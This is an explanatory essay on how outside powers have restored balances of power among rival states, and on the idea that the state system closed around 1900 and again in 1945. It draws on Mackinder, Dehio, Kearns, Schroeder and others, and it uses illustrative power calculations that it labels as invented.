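# Closed world systems and the loss of outside powers that could restore a balance

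## What is an outside power, and why does it matter to a balance of power?

An outside power is a state on the edge of a group of rival states, or beyond it, with resources that none of them controls. It matters most when one member of the group grows strong enough to threaten all the rest. The others may be too weak or too divided to stop that state by themselves, and outside help can then decide the struggle. In Europe, the standard example, the Habsburg rulers Charles V and Philip II, then Louis XIV and Napoleon in France, and then Germany in the two World Wars each tried to dominate the continent, and each lost to a coalition with support from Europe's edges or from overseas. The German historian Ludwig Dehio (1960), in *Germany and the Period of the Two World Wars*, treated these wars as a single series and argued that it ended in 1945, when the powers that had rescued Europe overshadowed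 it. Europe and those powers now belonged to one worldwide system. That system was closed, meaning that no significant power or open territory lay beyond its boundary, so no help could come from outside.

### The basic terms

A system of states is a group of states that must each take the others' behaviour into account in their plans. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, take this definition from the international relations scholars Hedley Bull and Adam Watson. Two kingdoms on opposite shores of an ocean, with no ships able to carry an army across, belong to separate systems. They become part of the same system once a ruler on one shore has to consider what the other kingdom will do in a war. Whether a power is outside a system therefore depends partly on timing, since it can count for little in anyone's plans for decades and then enter the system.

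The political scientist Ernst Haas counted eight definitions of "balance of power" in 1953. *Grand strategy* (McCallion 2024), an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, uses the phrase for both any distribution of capabilities among states and an equilibrium among them. The argument about outside powers needs something close to the equilibrium sense, a distribution of power in which no single state can dominate the others. One state may be much stronger than any other, as long as the rest can hold it off.

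A balance of power prevents hegemony, which is one state's effective control over the foreign policy of most others in its system. Kaufman and colleagues treat hegemony as a matter of degree and look at how much of a system one state controls. Polarity is a simpler count of the leading powers. A system with one is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with several multipolar. A unipolar system need not be a hegemony, because the strongest state may be far more powerful than its neighbours and still leave them to run their own foreign policies.

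States can resist a would-be hegemon by forming alliances against it (external balancing) or by building up their own strength (internal balancing), often by copying the leading state's army, tax system or technology. The opposite course is bandwagoning, or joining the strongest power. Kaufman and colleagues use these terms strictly. A state that allies with the potential hegemon to beat a local rival is bandwagoning, even if its motives are defensive, because its choice helps the one state that could dominate the whole system.

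Scholars disagree about whether states usually restore a balance of power after something upsets it. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism, held that states with no government above them tend to do so. According to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, theorists of hegemonic stability and of power transition think that dominant powers emerge repeatedly and that imbalance is the natural condition. If they are right, a system without an outside power may have very little protection against a dominant power, whereas in Waltz's view an outside power would be helpful but not necessary.

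### How a coalition fails from within

Suppose that in a hypothetical system, one state has 40 units of power and each of its four rivals has 15. The rivals have 60 units together, so the large state cannot win if all of them fight.

But three of them would also be enough, with 45 against 40, so each rival can conclude that the coalition will manage without its soldiers and money. If two states reason this way, the remaining two bring 30 against 40 and lose. This is the collective-action problem. When a hegemon is stopped, every state that would have lost its independence benefits, including those that contributed nothing, so states resist too little, as theorists in the tradition of the economist Mancur Olson argue. Students of international politics call leaving others to resist buck-passing. Distance encourages buck-passing. Kaufman and colleagues note that neighbours of the rising state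 have the most to fear and can fight from their own defences, while states further off must pay to move their forces and can hope that the neighbours will hold. Doubt also encourages it, because early in the contest nobody can be sure that the large state wants mastery, or that it is the only state that does.

Suppose one rival, a state of 15, joins the strong side. It may want a share of the spoils, or it may border the large state and prefer mild subordination to ruin. The large state's side rises from 40 to 55, and the opposition drops from 60 to 45. The gap shifts by 30 because the opposition loses 15 units and the large state's side gains them.

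A would-be hegemon can encourage other states not to balance against it. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui 2004) compares early modern Europe with ancient China, where one state conquered the rest, and criticizes balance-of-power theorists for treating the target states as the only ones with a strategy. It lists neutrality, appeasement and outright submission among the ways states avoid balancing. A ruler bent on domination can offer each of these on attractive terms, to one state at a time, and so break up the coalition before it fights.

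Suppose the large state then conquers a second rival and can use half of that rival's strength. It gains 7.5 units, giving its side 62.5 against 30. The choice of half is arbitrary, and in practice much depends on the actual share. Robert Gilpin, a realist who expected hegemons to rise and then decline, argued that expansion brings rising costs and falling returns, partly because a state's power weakens with distance from home and partly because conquered people resist. Hui accepts that such costs exist but denies that they are fixed, because a state with better officials and better tax collection can hold more territory and draw more from it. Scholars still dispute whether conquest is profitable in modern economies. In this example, though, the balance is lost even if the large state gains no strength from the conquest, because its side would still have 55 units against 30.

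Internal balancing doesn't easily solve the problem either. Even if the two surviving states made the large effort needed to raise their strength from 15 to 20 each, they would have a combined 40 against 62.5. Reforms on that scale also hurt powerful people at home, who resist them. The would-be hegemon can reform too, which is why Hui prefers the neutral term "self-strengthening" to "internal balancing", which suggests that only the defenders do it.

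Each defection makes the next state's resistance look more hopeless, and each conquest adds to the force the next victim must face. Theorists who expect a balance to restore itself assume negative feedback, in which a disturbance provokes opposition that counteracts it. Buck-passing, bandwagoning and profitable conquest produce positive feedback, in which the disturbance grows.

Then an outside power with 50 units enters against the large state. The opposition now has 80.

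| Stage (invented figures) | Would-be hegemon's side | States opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| All four rivals resist | 40 | 60 |
| One rival joins the strongest state | 55 | 45 |
| The strongest state conquers another rival and uses half its strength | 62.5 | 30 |
| An outside power with 50 enters | 62.5 | 80 |

One government controls all 50 of the outside power's units, so it can use them even if an ally hesitates. The original four powers had 60 units between them, but four separate governments decided how to use them. Kaufman and colleagues make a related point about ancient coalitions of cities and tribes, which tended to fragment when they faced an empire larger than any one of them.

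### Four tests of an outside reserve

An outside reserve is power that can enter a struggle against a would-be hegemon. A large country elsewhere counts as one only if it is beyond the would-be hegemon's control, strong enough, able to act in time, and willing. These four tests are a working device drawn from the historical accounts, not an established theory. Neither Dehio nor Kaufman and colleagues set them out as a list.

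Control comes first because hegemony is itself a kind of control. A state fails this test if another government decides whom it may fight, even if it keeps its own flag, parliament and army. In the example, if the large state could veto the use of the 50 units, they would not help the coalition. If it could command them, the last two rivals would face 112.5 units.

The two survivors have 30 and need more than 62.5, so the outside power must bring more than 32.5. Only the force that arrives counts. An outside power with 50 at home would fall short if distance and a lack of ships or bases kept 35% or more of that force from arriving.

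Even one more conquest before an outside power enters can leave its help insufficient. If the large state conquers another rival first, again at half value, it will have 70 units, while the last rival and the outside power will have 65 together. The outside power's 50 units would have been enough to win before that conquest.

Dehio thought much of Europe's fate between the wars depended on whether the United States was willing to act. In his reading, it entered the First World War because it had a real interest in preventing one power from uniting Europe. It withdrew after the peace. In the mid-1920s it returned, mostly through loans, and Europe had a few calmer years before it withdrew again in the world economic crisis. Dehio took this second withdrawal as the signal for Germany's race for revenge. One can doubt that American policy explains so much, but American decisions changed much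 faster than American resources did, which makes it hard to treat a reserve as a fixed quantity.

The tests conflict because the distance and water that keep a power out of the would-be hegemon's reach also make its help slower, more expensive and less urgent to its own citizens. The reasoning that makes neighbours the most likely balancers also implies that an outside power should be the most tempted to wait.

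Relying on an outside power is also risky, because a power strong enough to defeat a hegemon may be strong enough to become one. Kaufman and colleagues warn that states that side with a stronger but more distant power against a nearer, slightly weaker one may remove the main obstacle to the distant power's dominance. In the example, the rescuer ends the war as the largest state in the system. This risk may be smaller when the rescuer is a sea power. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) examined five centuries of alliances and found that coalitions often formed against would-be hegemons in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and the more naval power it held, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it were. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers care more about access to markets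 than about taking territory from other great powers. This is some reason to think a sea power can intervene without uniting other states against itself. The same reasoning does not cover a rescuer that comes by land, and Dehio described Russia as expanding into Europe during the same centuries in which it helped keep others from dominating the continent.

### Three ways for a system to be closed

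The word "closed" can refer to land, great powers or production, and writers who agree that the world has closed do not always mean the same thing.

A system is closed in territory when no unclaimed land remains. An expanding state can then gain land only by taking it from another state, and no new state can form out of reach of the existing ones. Open land matters because new powers can later form there. Kaufman and colleagues describe how an empire that absorbs its border states meets tribes that nobody had needed to consider before, and how pressure from the empire gives those tribes a reason to organise as states. This process is slow, so it would do little to help a coalition that is already losing a war.

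A system is closed to new great powers when every state strong enough to change the outcome has already taken a side or answers to the would-be hegemon. Threatened states then have no outside power to turn to for help, even if the system still contains unclaimed land.

Production is the least visible of the three. A system is closed in production when no one else has enough farms, mines, workshops and skilled people to feed and arm a serious force without the would-be hegemon's consent. Suppose the outside power in the example bought its fuel and steel from the state it meant to fight. It would look uncommitted, and it would have all 50 units on the day it declared war, but that strength would shrink as its stocks ran down.

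A system can be closed in one of these senses and open in another. By 1914 states had claimed nearly all the habitable land on earth, but the United States was outside the European alliances and had its own industry. A world split between two armed blocs may have no uncommitted great power, but if each bloc has its own mines and factories, neither can force the other to obey by cutting off its supplies. Closure also comes in degrees. Rome is the usual model of a single empire ruling a whole system, but Kaufman and colleagues point out that it had neighbours it did not control: Pictish tribes in Scotland, the larger German tribes, and the highly advanced Parthian Empire to the east.

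## Why did writers around 1900 say that the political world had closed?

By 1900 explorers had mapped nearly all the world's land, and states had claimed most of it. Several writers concluded that the kind of expansion Europeans had known since Columbus was over and that international politics would change as a result. The British geographer Halford Mackinder presented the best-known version of this argument to the Royal Geographical Society on 25 January 1904.

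### From the end of free land to the Eurasian pivot

In *The Geographical Pivot of History*, Mackinder (1904) called the previous four centuries the Columbian epoch and said it ended soon after 1900. Europe had expanded during that time against almost negligible resistance, he said, though this overlooks a great deal of fighting by the people Europeans conquered. By the end of the epoch, only the polar regions still offered explorers a chance of dramatic discovery. Farmers, miners and engineers had followed the explorers so closely that states claimed land almost as soon as anyone described it. On most continents a state could now gain territory only by war with another state, and he thought Asia was close to the same point.

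Mackinder therefore expected the world to "again" be a closed political system, this time of worldwide scope. He wrote "again" because medieval Christendom had been closed in the sense that its people could not expand out of it, although outsiders such as the Magyars and Mongols could ride in from the Asian steppe. He thought the invaders had unintentionally helped their victims by forcing them to combine, as when Franks, Goths and Romans fought together against Attila at Châlons. After 1900 the system would be closed in both directions, with no free land to expand into and no unknown people left to arrive.

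Mackinder explained the effect with a comparison from gunnery. A shell that lands in an earthwork does limited damage, but the same shell inside a ship or a large building wrecks the rigid structure around it. In the Columbian epoch, the force of social upheavals had dissipated in the unknown space around the European world. Now, he argued, their effects would come back from the far side of the globe and shatter whatever was weak in the world's politics and economy. He said little about how this would happen. His nearest example, late in the lecture, was that the United States, as a new power in the Pacific, affected the European balance through Russia.

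Spencer Wilkinson, a writer on naval strategy, put the idea more plainly in the discussion afterwards. He said that fifty years earlier statesmen had played on a few squares of a chessboard and the rest had been vacant, whereas now every move had to take account of all the squares. He thought the idea was not altogether new, and he attributed the change to steam navigation. This differs from the cause Mackinder had stressed, since steamships connect places whether or not anyone has claimed the land between them.

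Closure led Mackinder to what he called relative efficiency. A state that can't add free land can still improve its position by becoming better organised and more productive than its rivals. He thought statesmen were probably half aware of this already and were turning their attention from expansion to efficiency.

How strong a state can become depends partly on its territory, so Mackinder turned to physical geography. He treated Europe and Asia as one landmass of 21 million square miles. Rivers in about nine million of those, in the centre and north, ran into salt lakes or the frozen Arctic, so ships could not enter from the ocean. For a thousand years horsemen from this interior had attacked the settled lands around it. The sea route round the Cape of Good Hope then let Europeans press on the horsemen from behind. Mackinder argued that railways were now shifting the advantage back to the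 interior. Goods sent by sea usually had to be handled four times, at the factory, the two wharves and the inland warehouse, while a railway truck could run straight from factory to warehouse. Russian trains already had a clear run of 6,000 miles to Vladivostok, although the Siberian part was a single, precarious line.

Mackinder called this interior the pivot area. An inner crescent of Germany, Austria, Turkey, India and China surrounded it, and an outer crescent of Britain, South Africa, Australia, the United States, Canada and Japan lay beyond that. If Russia, the pivot state, expanded over the edges of Eurasia, it could use the continent's resources to build fleets, "and the empire of the world would then be in sight". This might happen if Russia and Germany became allies.

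The idea of a Eurasian pivot does not follow from closure. Someone can accept that all land has an owner and still doubt that railways favour the middle of Eurasia. Railways could also have strengthened Russia while free land remained elsewhere. Closure made Russian gains more serious because rivals could no longer make up for them by claiming new territory overseas.

### Outer powers in a closed world

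In Mackinder's closed world, powers outside the pivot state could still oppose it. He described the outer crescent as a ring of bases for sea power that the land power of Eurasia could not reach. If Russia and Germany combined, he expected France to join the overseas powers. France, Italy, Egypt, India and Korea would then serve as bridgeheads where navies supported armies, forcing Russia and Germany to put resources into soldiers that they might have put into ships. He cited as a precedent Wellington's campaign against Napoleon's armies from a sea base in Portugal. In the terms of the previous section, Mackinder's system was closed in territory but open in that great powers remained free to resist.

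Wilkinson believed that an island state with a strong navy could hold the balance between divided continental powers, as Britain had done, and he saw no reason why Japan should not do the same on the other side of Eurasia. Mackinder agreed, and said the future of the world depended on maintaining this balance. But he worried that more than 40 million people already lived on the Russian steppe, which was far from full, while population growth was slowing in France, in Britain and among native-born Americans. He added that South America might come in to help.

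Leo Amery, later a Conservative minister, made a sharper objection. He thought that very few states had risen to great power by land or sea alone. Rome needed a fleet to beat Carthage, and British sea power rested on British industry. He also doubted Mackinder's case for railways, since it would take fifteen or twenty parallel lines to match ships in moving troops. He predicted that once aircraft supplemented ships and trains, location would lose much of its importance, and the people with "the industrial power and the power of invention and of science" would defeat all others, whether they lived on an island or in the middle of a continent. He said this less than six weeks after the Wright brothers' first powered flight, which the British press had barely reported, according to *It's That Man Again*, a post on the history blog Airminded.

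Mackinder fully agreed with Amery that sea power rested on industrial wealth, but he replied that no navy could move the largest armies, and recalled that Germany had marched nearly a million men into France. He feared that Russia would acquire industrial wealth in Siberia and European Russia, conquer some of the surrounding lands, and use both to build a fleet. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about whether geography would decide where industry grew. If Amery was right, a state could become a world power from almost anywhere, and a map of the pivot and its crescents would be a poor guide to where the next power would emerge.

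### The revisions of 1919 and 1943

In *Democratic Ideals and Reality*, Mackinder (1919) wrote that the First World War had confirmed his views. He renamed the pivot the Heartland and called Europe, Asia and Africa together the World-Island. He warned that whoever ruled Eastern Europe would command the Heartland, and through it the World-Island and the world. According to the website Classics of Strategy, in the 1904 lecture and later writings he came to think that motor vehicles and modern roads, as well as railways, would help land power gain on sea power.

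Mackinder's 1919 book goes further than his lecture in describing where a closed system leads. He argued that great wars come from the unequal growth of nations, which results largely from the uneven distribution of fertile land and strategic positions. He thought the arrangement of land and sea favoured the growth of empires "and in the end of a single World Empire", though he did not consider this inevitable. He wanted the new League of Nations to counteract it, with a tier of independent states between Germany and Russia. But he also warned that world tyranny could come from an international body strong enough to restrain a lawless state, as well as from one nation conquering all the others.

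Mackinder returned to the subject again during the Second World War. The Diplomat (2015) recounts that the editor of *Foreign Affairs* asked him, at 82, to update his ideas, and that the resulting article of July 1943, "The Round World and the Winning of the Peace", described other important regions besides the Heartland. In one of these, the North Atlantic and the countries around it, France would serve as a bridgehead, Britain as an airfield protected by water, and the eastern United States and Canada as a reserve of trained manpower, farming and industry. He also expected India and China to become another counterweight. The Soviet Union held the Heartland by then, and he thought it would be the greatest land power on earth if it defeated Germany. But he was more confident than in 1904 that other regions could balance it.

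### What Turner, Lenin and Valéry thought had run out

Before Mackinder, the American historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued in 1893 that the frontier had shaped American democracy and that its history was over. *Closed space and political practice* (Kearns, 1984), a study of both men, sets out Turner's reasoning. He held that each time the frontier moved west, settlers had to begin again with simple conditions, which wore away European habits and fostered independence and individualism. Free land had therefore been a safety valve as well as a source of wealth, and without it Americans would have to protect democracy through ideals and legislation. Turner was writing about one country, and the end of its open land did not directly affect whether any state could dominate the others.

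In *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*, written in 1916 and published the next year, Lenin argued that the great powers had finished dividing the world, so territory could now pass only from one owner to another. Africa was the clearest case. By the figures he used, colonial powers held about a tenth of it in 1876 and about nine-tenths by 1900. He also argued that capitalist economies grow at different speeds, so a division that matched the powers' strength at one date would not match it twenty years later. A latecomer such as Germany could no longer take unclaimed land, and Lenin expected the powers to settle the mismatch by war, with peaceful agreements as truces in between. Mackinder's explanation in 1919 also began with unequal growth, but he attributed it to land and geographical position rather than capital.

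In the foreword to his essay collection *Regards sur le monde actuel* (1931), the French poet Paul Valéry wrote that the age of the finite world was beginning. He argued that states had surveyed and shared out all the habitable land, and that nobody could any longer confine the consequences of a political act to the place where it began. Valéry traced his unease to two wars of the 1890s, Japan's against China and the United States' against Spain. In both, a power outside Europe won with methods that Europeans had developed.

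### Political uses of closure

Kearns argues that these theories owed more to the politics of their time than to evidence that space had run out. Evolutionary biology had great prestige in public debate around 1900, and writers who held that societies had filled the available space could present politics as a struggle for survival. Turner's history suited the reformers of the Progressive movement, who wanted government to curb the big corporations. Mackinder's theory supported a programme for the British Empire. He had begun as a free trader, and the abstract of *The imperial vision of Halford Mackinder* describes how, between 1899 and 1903, he came to favour tariffs and a union of Britain and its dominions with one fleet and one foreign policy. American Diplomacy's *Mackinder's World* (2000) reports that in 1902 he was already warning that Russia and the United States, each with the resources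 of half a continent, endangered Britain's lead.

An idea can be useful to the people who hold it and still be true, but Kearns also has factual evidence against closure, which is harder to dismiss. Americans settled more land under the Homestead Act of 1862 after 1890 than before. He accepts that states had nominally divided most of the non-capitalist world by 1900, but points out that white emigration continued and that colonial economic penetration had not yet peaked. A state could close off a territory on the map decades before it settled the land or made much use of it.

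Other writers also believed that the world had closed but drew different policies from it, so the belief evidently did not commit anyone to empire. The American social scientist William Graham Sumner opposed political imperialism but favoured economic imperialism. In Britain James Bryce, a professor and Member of Parliament like Mackinder, argued that the shrinking of the world supported national self-determination.

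Kearns (2004), in *The political pivot of geography*, also contrasts Mackinder with Peter Kropotkin, a Russian anarchist and geographer who lived in exile in Britain and often spoke at the Royal Geographical Society. Kearns reads Mackinder's closed system as a biological view of nations, in which they must compete or die. Kropotkin thought this was bad biology. He argued that higher animals often cooperate with members of their own species, which helps them cope with other species and their surroundings. He wanted schools to teach that political frontiers were "relics of a barbarous past". He thought people in a full world had as much reason to help one another as to fight, and that the habit of fighting came from states and property rather than a shortage of land.

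Kropotkin and Mackinder also disagreed about the steppe. In a paper given to the Society in February 1904, Kropotkin argued that Central Asia had dried out since the last Ice Age and that this had driven its peoples outwards. Mackinder replied by letter that these peoples had always been nomads and had come for plunder. He expected his formula to fit both past and future, so he needed the physical setting to stay roughly constant. Scholars still dispute whether that makes him a determinist. He told his audience in 1904 that man initiates and nature in large measure controls. The international relations scholar Lucian Ashworth sees in his work a complex mixture of geography and the influence of ideas, while Kearns doubts that Mackinder gave ideas much of a role.

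### Which of Mackinder's claims can be tested?

Mackinder's description of the world's land as already claimed was nearly right in legal terms. States went on trying to expand, as Japan did in Manchuria in 1931 and Italy did in Ethiopia in 1935, but they did so at the expense of existing states. Lenin had predicted this. Mackinder had allowed for it, but it fits poorly with his suggestion that statesmen were giving up expansion for efficiency.

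Historians could in principle test Mackinder's claim about echoing shocks by comparing how far wars and financial crises spread before and after 1900. The results would be hard to interpret, because he combined two causes. A shock may travel because no empty space remains to absorb it, or because ships, cables, loans and alliances carry it. Britain and France fought the Seven Years' War on several continents in the 1750s, and the financial panic of 1857 crossed the Atlantic, both while a great deal of land was still open to European settlement. This suggests that connection can spread a shock without closure. It doesn't show whether closure makes the damage worse. The First World War can't settle that question either, because by 1914 the world was both closed and far better connected.

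The pivot was a forecast, and five days after the lecture The Spectator (1904) called it a dream. The magazine doubted that Russians could fill northern Asia with industry when the Chinese had not done so in a thousand years, and it expected the surrounding states to resist to exhaustion before submitting. The geographer Robin Butlin notes that the Japanese navy attacked the Russians at Port Arthur within a fortnight of the lecture. Japan went on to win the war, but an early Russian defeat does not refute a forecast about the effects of railways over a century. The fact that no Heartland empire has ruled the world does not refute it either, because Mackinder's warning depended on Russia first taking the edges of Eurasia. These conditions make it hard to say what result would have proved him wrong. Amery's rival forecast, that industry and science would matter more than geographical position,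 is easier to check, and the American part in both World Wars supports it.

*The Spectator* also objected that some new factor always upsets political prophecies, and that Russia had no more expected serious resistance from Japan than from Java. Japan had been on European maps for centuries and became a great power by reorganising itself, so new great powers could still emerge outside Europe even when no land was left to discover. The United States also entered two European wars after Mackinder's date for closure, which is why Dehio's argument implies a much later date, 1945.

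## How did outside powers restore the European balance until 1945, and why did that stop?

Ludwig Dehio (1888–1963) explained both the rescues and their end with a single mechanism. He worked in the Prussian state archives between the wars and ran the state archive in Marburg after 1945. His main book, *Gleichgewicht oder Hegemonie* (1948), appeared in English as *The Precarious Balance* in 1962. *Ludwig Dehio*, Luigi Majocchi's introduction to his thought, traces his work to the argument over German guilt. Dehio rejected the idea that Germans had a special taste for conquest and placed them in a series with the Spanish and the French. A German writing just after the war had obvious reasons to like that conclusion, but Dehio did not use it as an excuse and insisted that his country face the terrible part it had played.

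### How the mechanism worked

According to EHNE, a digital encyclopedia of European history, the Roman tradition held that a group of states would be stable only if one of them dominated the rest. In the sixteenth century the balance of power became the main alternative. Dehio thought it was the only thing Europe's states ever agreed on. Each state wanted to stop any other from uniting the West, because it would lose its own sovereignty if that happened.

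When Spain, France or Germany came close to supremacy, the others formed a coalition. Dehio thought the coalition won only because the flanking powers joined it and brought resources from outside Europe. The sea powers in the west drew on overseas territories, and the land powers in the east drew on Eurasia. A ruler could conquer most of his neighbours and still be unable to cut off these supplies.

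In Dehio's account, each of these wars centred on a conflict between the strongest continental state and the leading sea power. The continental state usually won its greatest victories early, while the sea power reached its full strength only as the war went on. Britain also had experience of such wars, whereas each continental challenger was new to the role and had good military plans but poor political ones. No challenger passed its experience on to the next, which helps explain why rulers kept trying to dominate Europe even though every earlier attempt had failed.

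Each rescue left the continental states weaker relative to the flanking powers. While the continental states fought one another inside much the same borders, the flanking powers used the wars to expand elsewhere. As an illustration with invented figures, say the continental states have 100 units of power between them and the flanking powers have 20. If each war leaves the continent's total unchanged and increases the flanking powers' strength by half, they will have 30 units after one war, 45 after two, 67.5 after three and just over 100 after four. The flanking powers will then be stronger than all the continental states combined, even though no single war looked like the end of the old order.

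Dehio added a second factor, the rivalry between the flanking powers. In the first two centuries they had acted only as protectors of the European system. Russia's rise after 1700 changed this, and between bids for supremacy the main conflict was increasingly between Russia and the sea powers. Both wanted the continent divided so that they could expand outside it, but Russia was also taking land along Europe's eastern edge. They put the quarrel aside whenever there was a new bid for supremacy and resumed it after the bid was defeated.

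Kirkus Reviews, in its notice of the English edition of Dehio's book, names Leopold von Ranke, Alexis de Tocqueville and John Robert Seeley as his forerunners. Ranke, the German historian, described in an 1833 essay how other powers had risen to check Louis XIV. Tocqueville predicted in 1835 that America and Russia would each one day control the fate of half the world. The British historian Seeley argued in 1883 that steam and electricity made it possible to hold very large states together, and that Russia and the United States would soon dwarf France and Germany. Dehio connected these ideas by arguing that the process Ranke admired had helped to produce the giant powers that Tocqueville and Seeley foresaw.

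### What the flanking powers gained

Dehio described the gains in broad terms. The table lists the main ones for each bid, most of them from the peace settlements.

| Aspirant | Flanking powers that opposed it | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| Charles V | Ottoman Empire; England at times | Ottomans: most of Hungary. England: little |
| Philip II | England; the Dutch at sea | Openings in Atlantic and Asian trade; Dutch independence in practice |
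| Louis XIV | England (Britain from 1707); the Dutch Republic | Britain: Gibraltar, Minorca, Newfoundland, Nova Scotia |
| Napoleon | Britain; Russia | Britain: naval supremacy, the Cape, Ceylon, Malta. Russia: Finland, Bessarabia, most of central Poland |
| Germany, 1914–1918 | Britain; Russia until 1917; United States from 1917 | Britain: territories in Africa and the Middle East. United States: the position of chief creditor. Russia lost land |
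| Germany under Hitler | Britain; Soviet Union; United States | Soviet Union: control of Eastern Europe. United States: leadership of the West. Britain: almost nothing |

The flanking powers grew as a group, but some exhausted themselves. The Dutch Republic never fully recovered from the cost of fighting Louis XIV. Britain emerged from the First World War with more territory but large debts to the United States, and the Second left it nearly bankrupt. Naval leadership passed from the Dutch to the British and then to the Americans, each time to a state with a larger resource base and, in the American case, much further away. By 1945 no larger and more distant sea power was left to take over from the United States. Dehio's mechanism therefore required new powers to succeed the exhausted ones, as well as a power able to intervene in each war.

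### Dehio on 1917, 1919 and 1945

Before 1914 Germany's leaders thought they were opposing a would-be hegemon, not repeating Napoleon's attempt to become one. According to Majocchi, German historians such as Otto Hintze and Hans Delbrück applied Ranke's idea of a European balance to the whole world. In their view, Britain was now seeking hegemony, and Germany would lead the resistance by building a fleet. Hintze hoped that other peoples living under British naval supremacy would join in. Britain was defending the balance within Europe, where Germany already had a partial supremacy. Each government said it wanted a balance of power and accused the other of seeking hegemony. But Germany could not turn its full strength to the sea until it had secured the continent, so its attempt to create a balance at sea began with war on France and an invasion of Belgium.

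Dehio saw American entry into the war in 1917 as a break with the past because Europe had, for the first time, failed to defeat a would-be hegemon by its own efforts. In the same year, revolution began to take Russia, another outside power, out of the war.

Dehio thought the peace of 1919 failed because the victors restored the old European system without the powers that had made earlier settlements last. President Wilson had proposed replacing that system with a worldwide commonwealth of nations under American and British leadership. Several strong states had surrounded France after 1815, but Germany in 1919 had no natural counterweight on the continent. Russia was outside the system, the United States soon withdrew, and France lost the guarantee it had expected from Britain and America. The victors therefore had to rely on artificial restrictions in the treaty to hold Germany down. Dehio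 also judged that defeat had damaged Germany much less than it had damaged Spain in the seventeenth century or France in the nineteenth.

This part of Dehio's argument is persuasive about how Germany was able to try again, but less so about its reasons for doing so. He did not think the balance of power explained everything. He thought Germany would not have recovered so fast if economic misery had not spurred it on, and he called Hitler an essential condition for the Second World War.

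In that war the British and Americans kept Russia fighting on their side to the end, which the Allies had failed to do in 1917. Victory left the United States and Russia far stronger than any state between them. In Dehio's view, their rivalry could become a struggle for world hegemony only once the last struggle for Europe ended in 1945. Until then events in Europe had largely driven events elsewhere, and afterwards the reverse was true.

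### How far outside was Russia after 1700?

By the definition of a system, Russia was part of the European one. Dehio called it alien to the West but accepted that it belonged to the West's political system. By the mid-eighteenth century, no government in Vienna or Berlin could plan a war without considering what Russia would do. Schroeder (1986), in *The 19th-Century International System*, notes that Austria and France tried and failed to keep Russia from dominating Poland and the Ottoman Empire. He also lists rulers and statesmen who had no nineteenth-century counterpart, among them Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. The list also includes three leaders of states that Dehio counted among Europe's rescuers: Catherine the Great, Stalin, and the elder Pitt, who directed Britain's war effort in the Seven Years' War.

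Russia did have resources that an invader could not control. Napoleon occupied Moscow in 1812 and still had to retreat. In 1941 the German army overran much of the Soviet Union's industrial west, but the Soviet government moved factories to the Urals and beyond and kept producing. Long after Russia had joined Europe's diplomatic system, its production and depth of territory still made it an outside power.

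Dehio's account makes intervention by outside powers look more automatic than it was, because those powers were not reliably willing to fight. Alexander I allied with Napoleon in 1807, and Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in 1939. Russia entered the final struggle each time because it was invaded. The United States also entered the wars of 1917 and 1941 after attacks, first on its ships and then on its fleet at Pearl Harbor, although it had already been lending or supplying on a large scale. If Napoleon and Hitler had left Russia alone, it might have stayed out for much longer.

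His use of "Europe" also shifts. He says that the coalitions always needed help from outside, but also that 1917 was the first time Europe failed to master a threat by its own efforts. Both statements can be true only if Britain and Russia count as outsiders in the first and as Europeans in the second. It would be clearer to say that coalitions within the system had long depended on members with resources beyond it, and that by 1917 even these were not enough. Of the successive powers whose resources the coalitions drew on, only the United States had stayed out of European alliances for a century before it intervened.

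### Did European rulers face limits at home?

Outside help may also have mattered less than Dehio thought because European rulers were bad at conquest. The Danish political scientist Jørgen Møller argued in 2014 that Europe avoided hegemony largely because nobles, clergy and towns limited what rulers could do inside their own states. *The Medieval Roots of Democracy* (2015) provides part of the history behind this kind of explanation. The military revolution of the sixteenth century made armies much bigger and more expensive, and large-scale state-building followed. Strong institutions for constraining rulers already existed by then, so a king who wanted such an army had to bargain for the money.

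This fits the Habsburg cases well. Philip II's attempts to tax and control the Netherlands helped to cause a revolt that drained his treasury for decades. The provincial assemblies organised much of the resistance, and England did little for the rebels in the early years. Philip was not close to governing a continent, since he couldn't collect taxes from his own provinces without a war.

Møller's explanation fits the later cases badly. The French Revolution had abolished the privileges of nobles, clergy and towns before Napoleon took power, and he could conscript on a scale that no Bourbon king had managed. Hitler had removed every independent political body in Germany before he went to war. The bids for dominance that took the largest coalitions to defeat were those of rulers who faced the weakest limits at home. Møller's explanation therefore fits the first two centuries better, and Dehio's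 fits the last two better.

The explanations also overlap. *The Medieval Roots of Democracy* points out that rulers could channel their authority through the same institutions that checked them. Britain is the best example. After 1688 Parliament controlled taxation, and lenders trusted a government backed by Parliament more than they trusted the French crown. Cheap credit paid for the navy and for subsidies to continental allies. The western reserve was therefore so strong partly because its government faced effective limits at home.

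### Did agreed restraint replace the balance after 1815?

Schroeder objects that Dehio's series of bids for dominance does not account for the nineteenth century. He argues that the system itself had changed, so no state tried to dominate Europe between Napoleon's defeat and about 1890. The settlement of 1815 guaranteed the existence and status of every great power, including defeated France. The powers also kept smaller states between them as buffers and separated European politics from their quarrels overseas.

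Schroeder supports this with battlefield deaths in European wars, using figures from the political scientist Jack Levy. About 1,858,000 soldiers died in 1715–1792 and 635,000 in 1815–1914. The second period was longer, and Europe's population had nearly doubled by then. Adjusting for both, Schroeder estimates that the yearly death rate was seven or eight times higher in the eighteenth century than in the nineteenth. He left out the wars of 1792–1815, which would have widened the gap, so that nobody could ask him to add the First World War to the nineteenth-century total. He warns that the statistics are unreliable, but a gap this large would remain even if they contained large errors.

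The mid-century crises are better evidence for restraint, because goodwill cannot explain it. In 1848–1850 revolutions broke out across the continent, and fighting in northern Italy and Schleswig-Holstein involved major powers. Yet by the end no two great powers had fought each other and no international boundary had moved. A few years later Britain and France went to war with Russia in the Crimea and used every means they had to bring in Austria, Prussia and other neutrals, but only Sardinia-Piedmont joined.

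Schroeder finds that Britain and Russia were neither enemies nor close allies from 1815 until 1853. They were rivals in Asia, but for decades they mostly kept that rivalry out of their dealings in Europe. This conflicts with Dehio's scheme, which allows for quiet intervals between bids for hegemony but suggests that the flanking powers will be open rivals during them.

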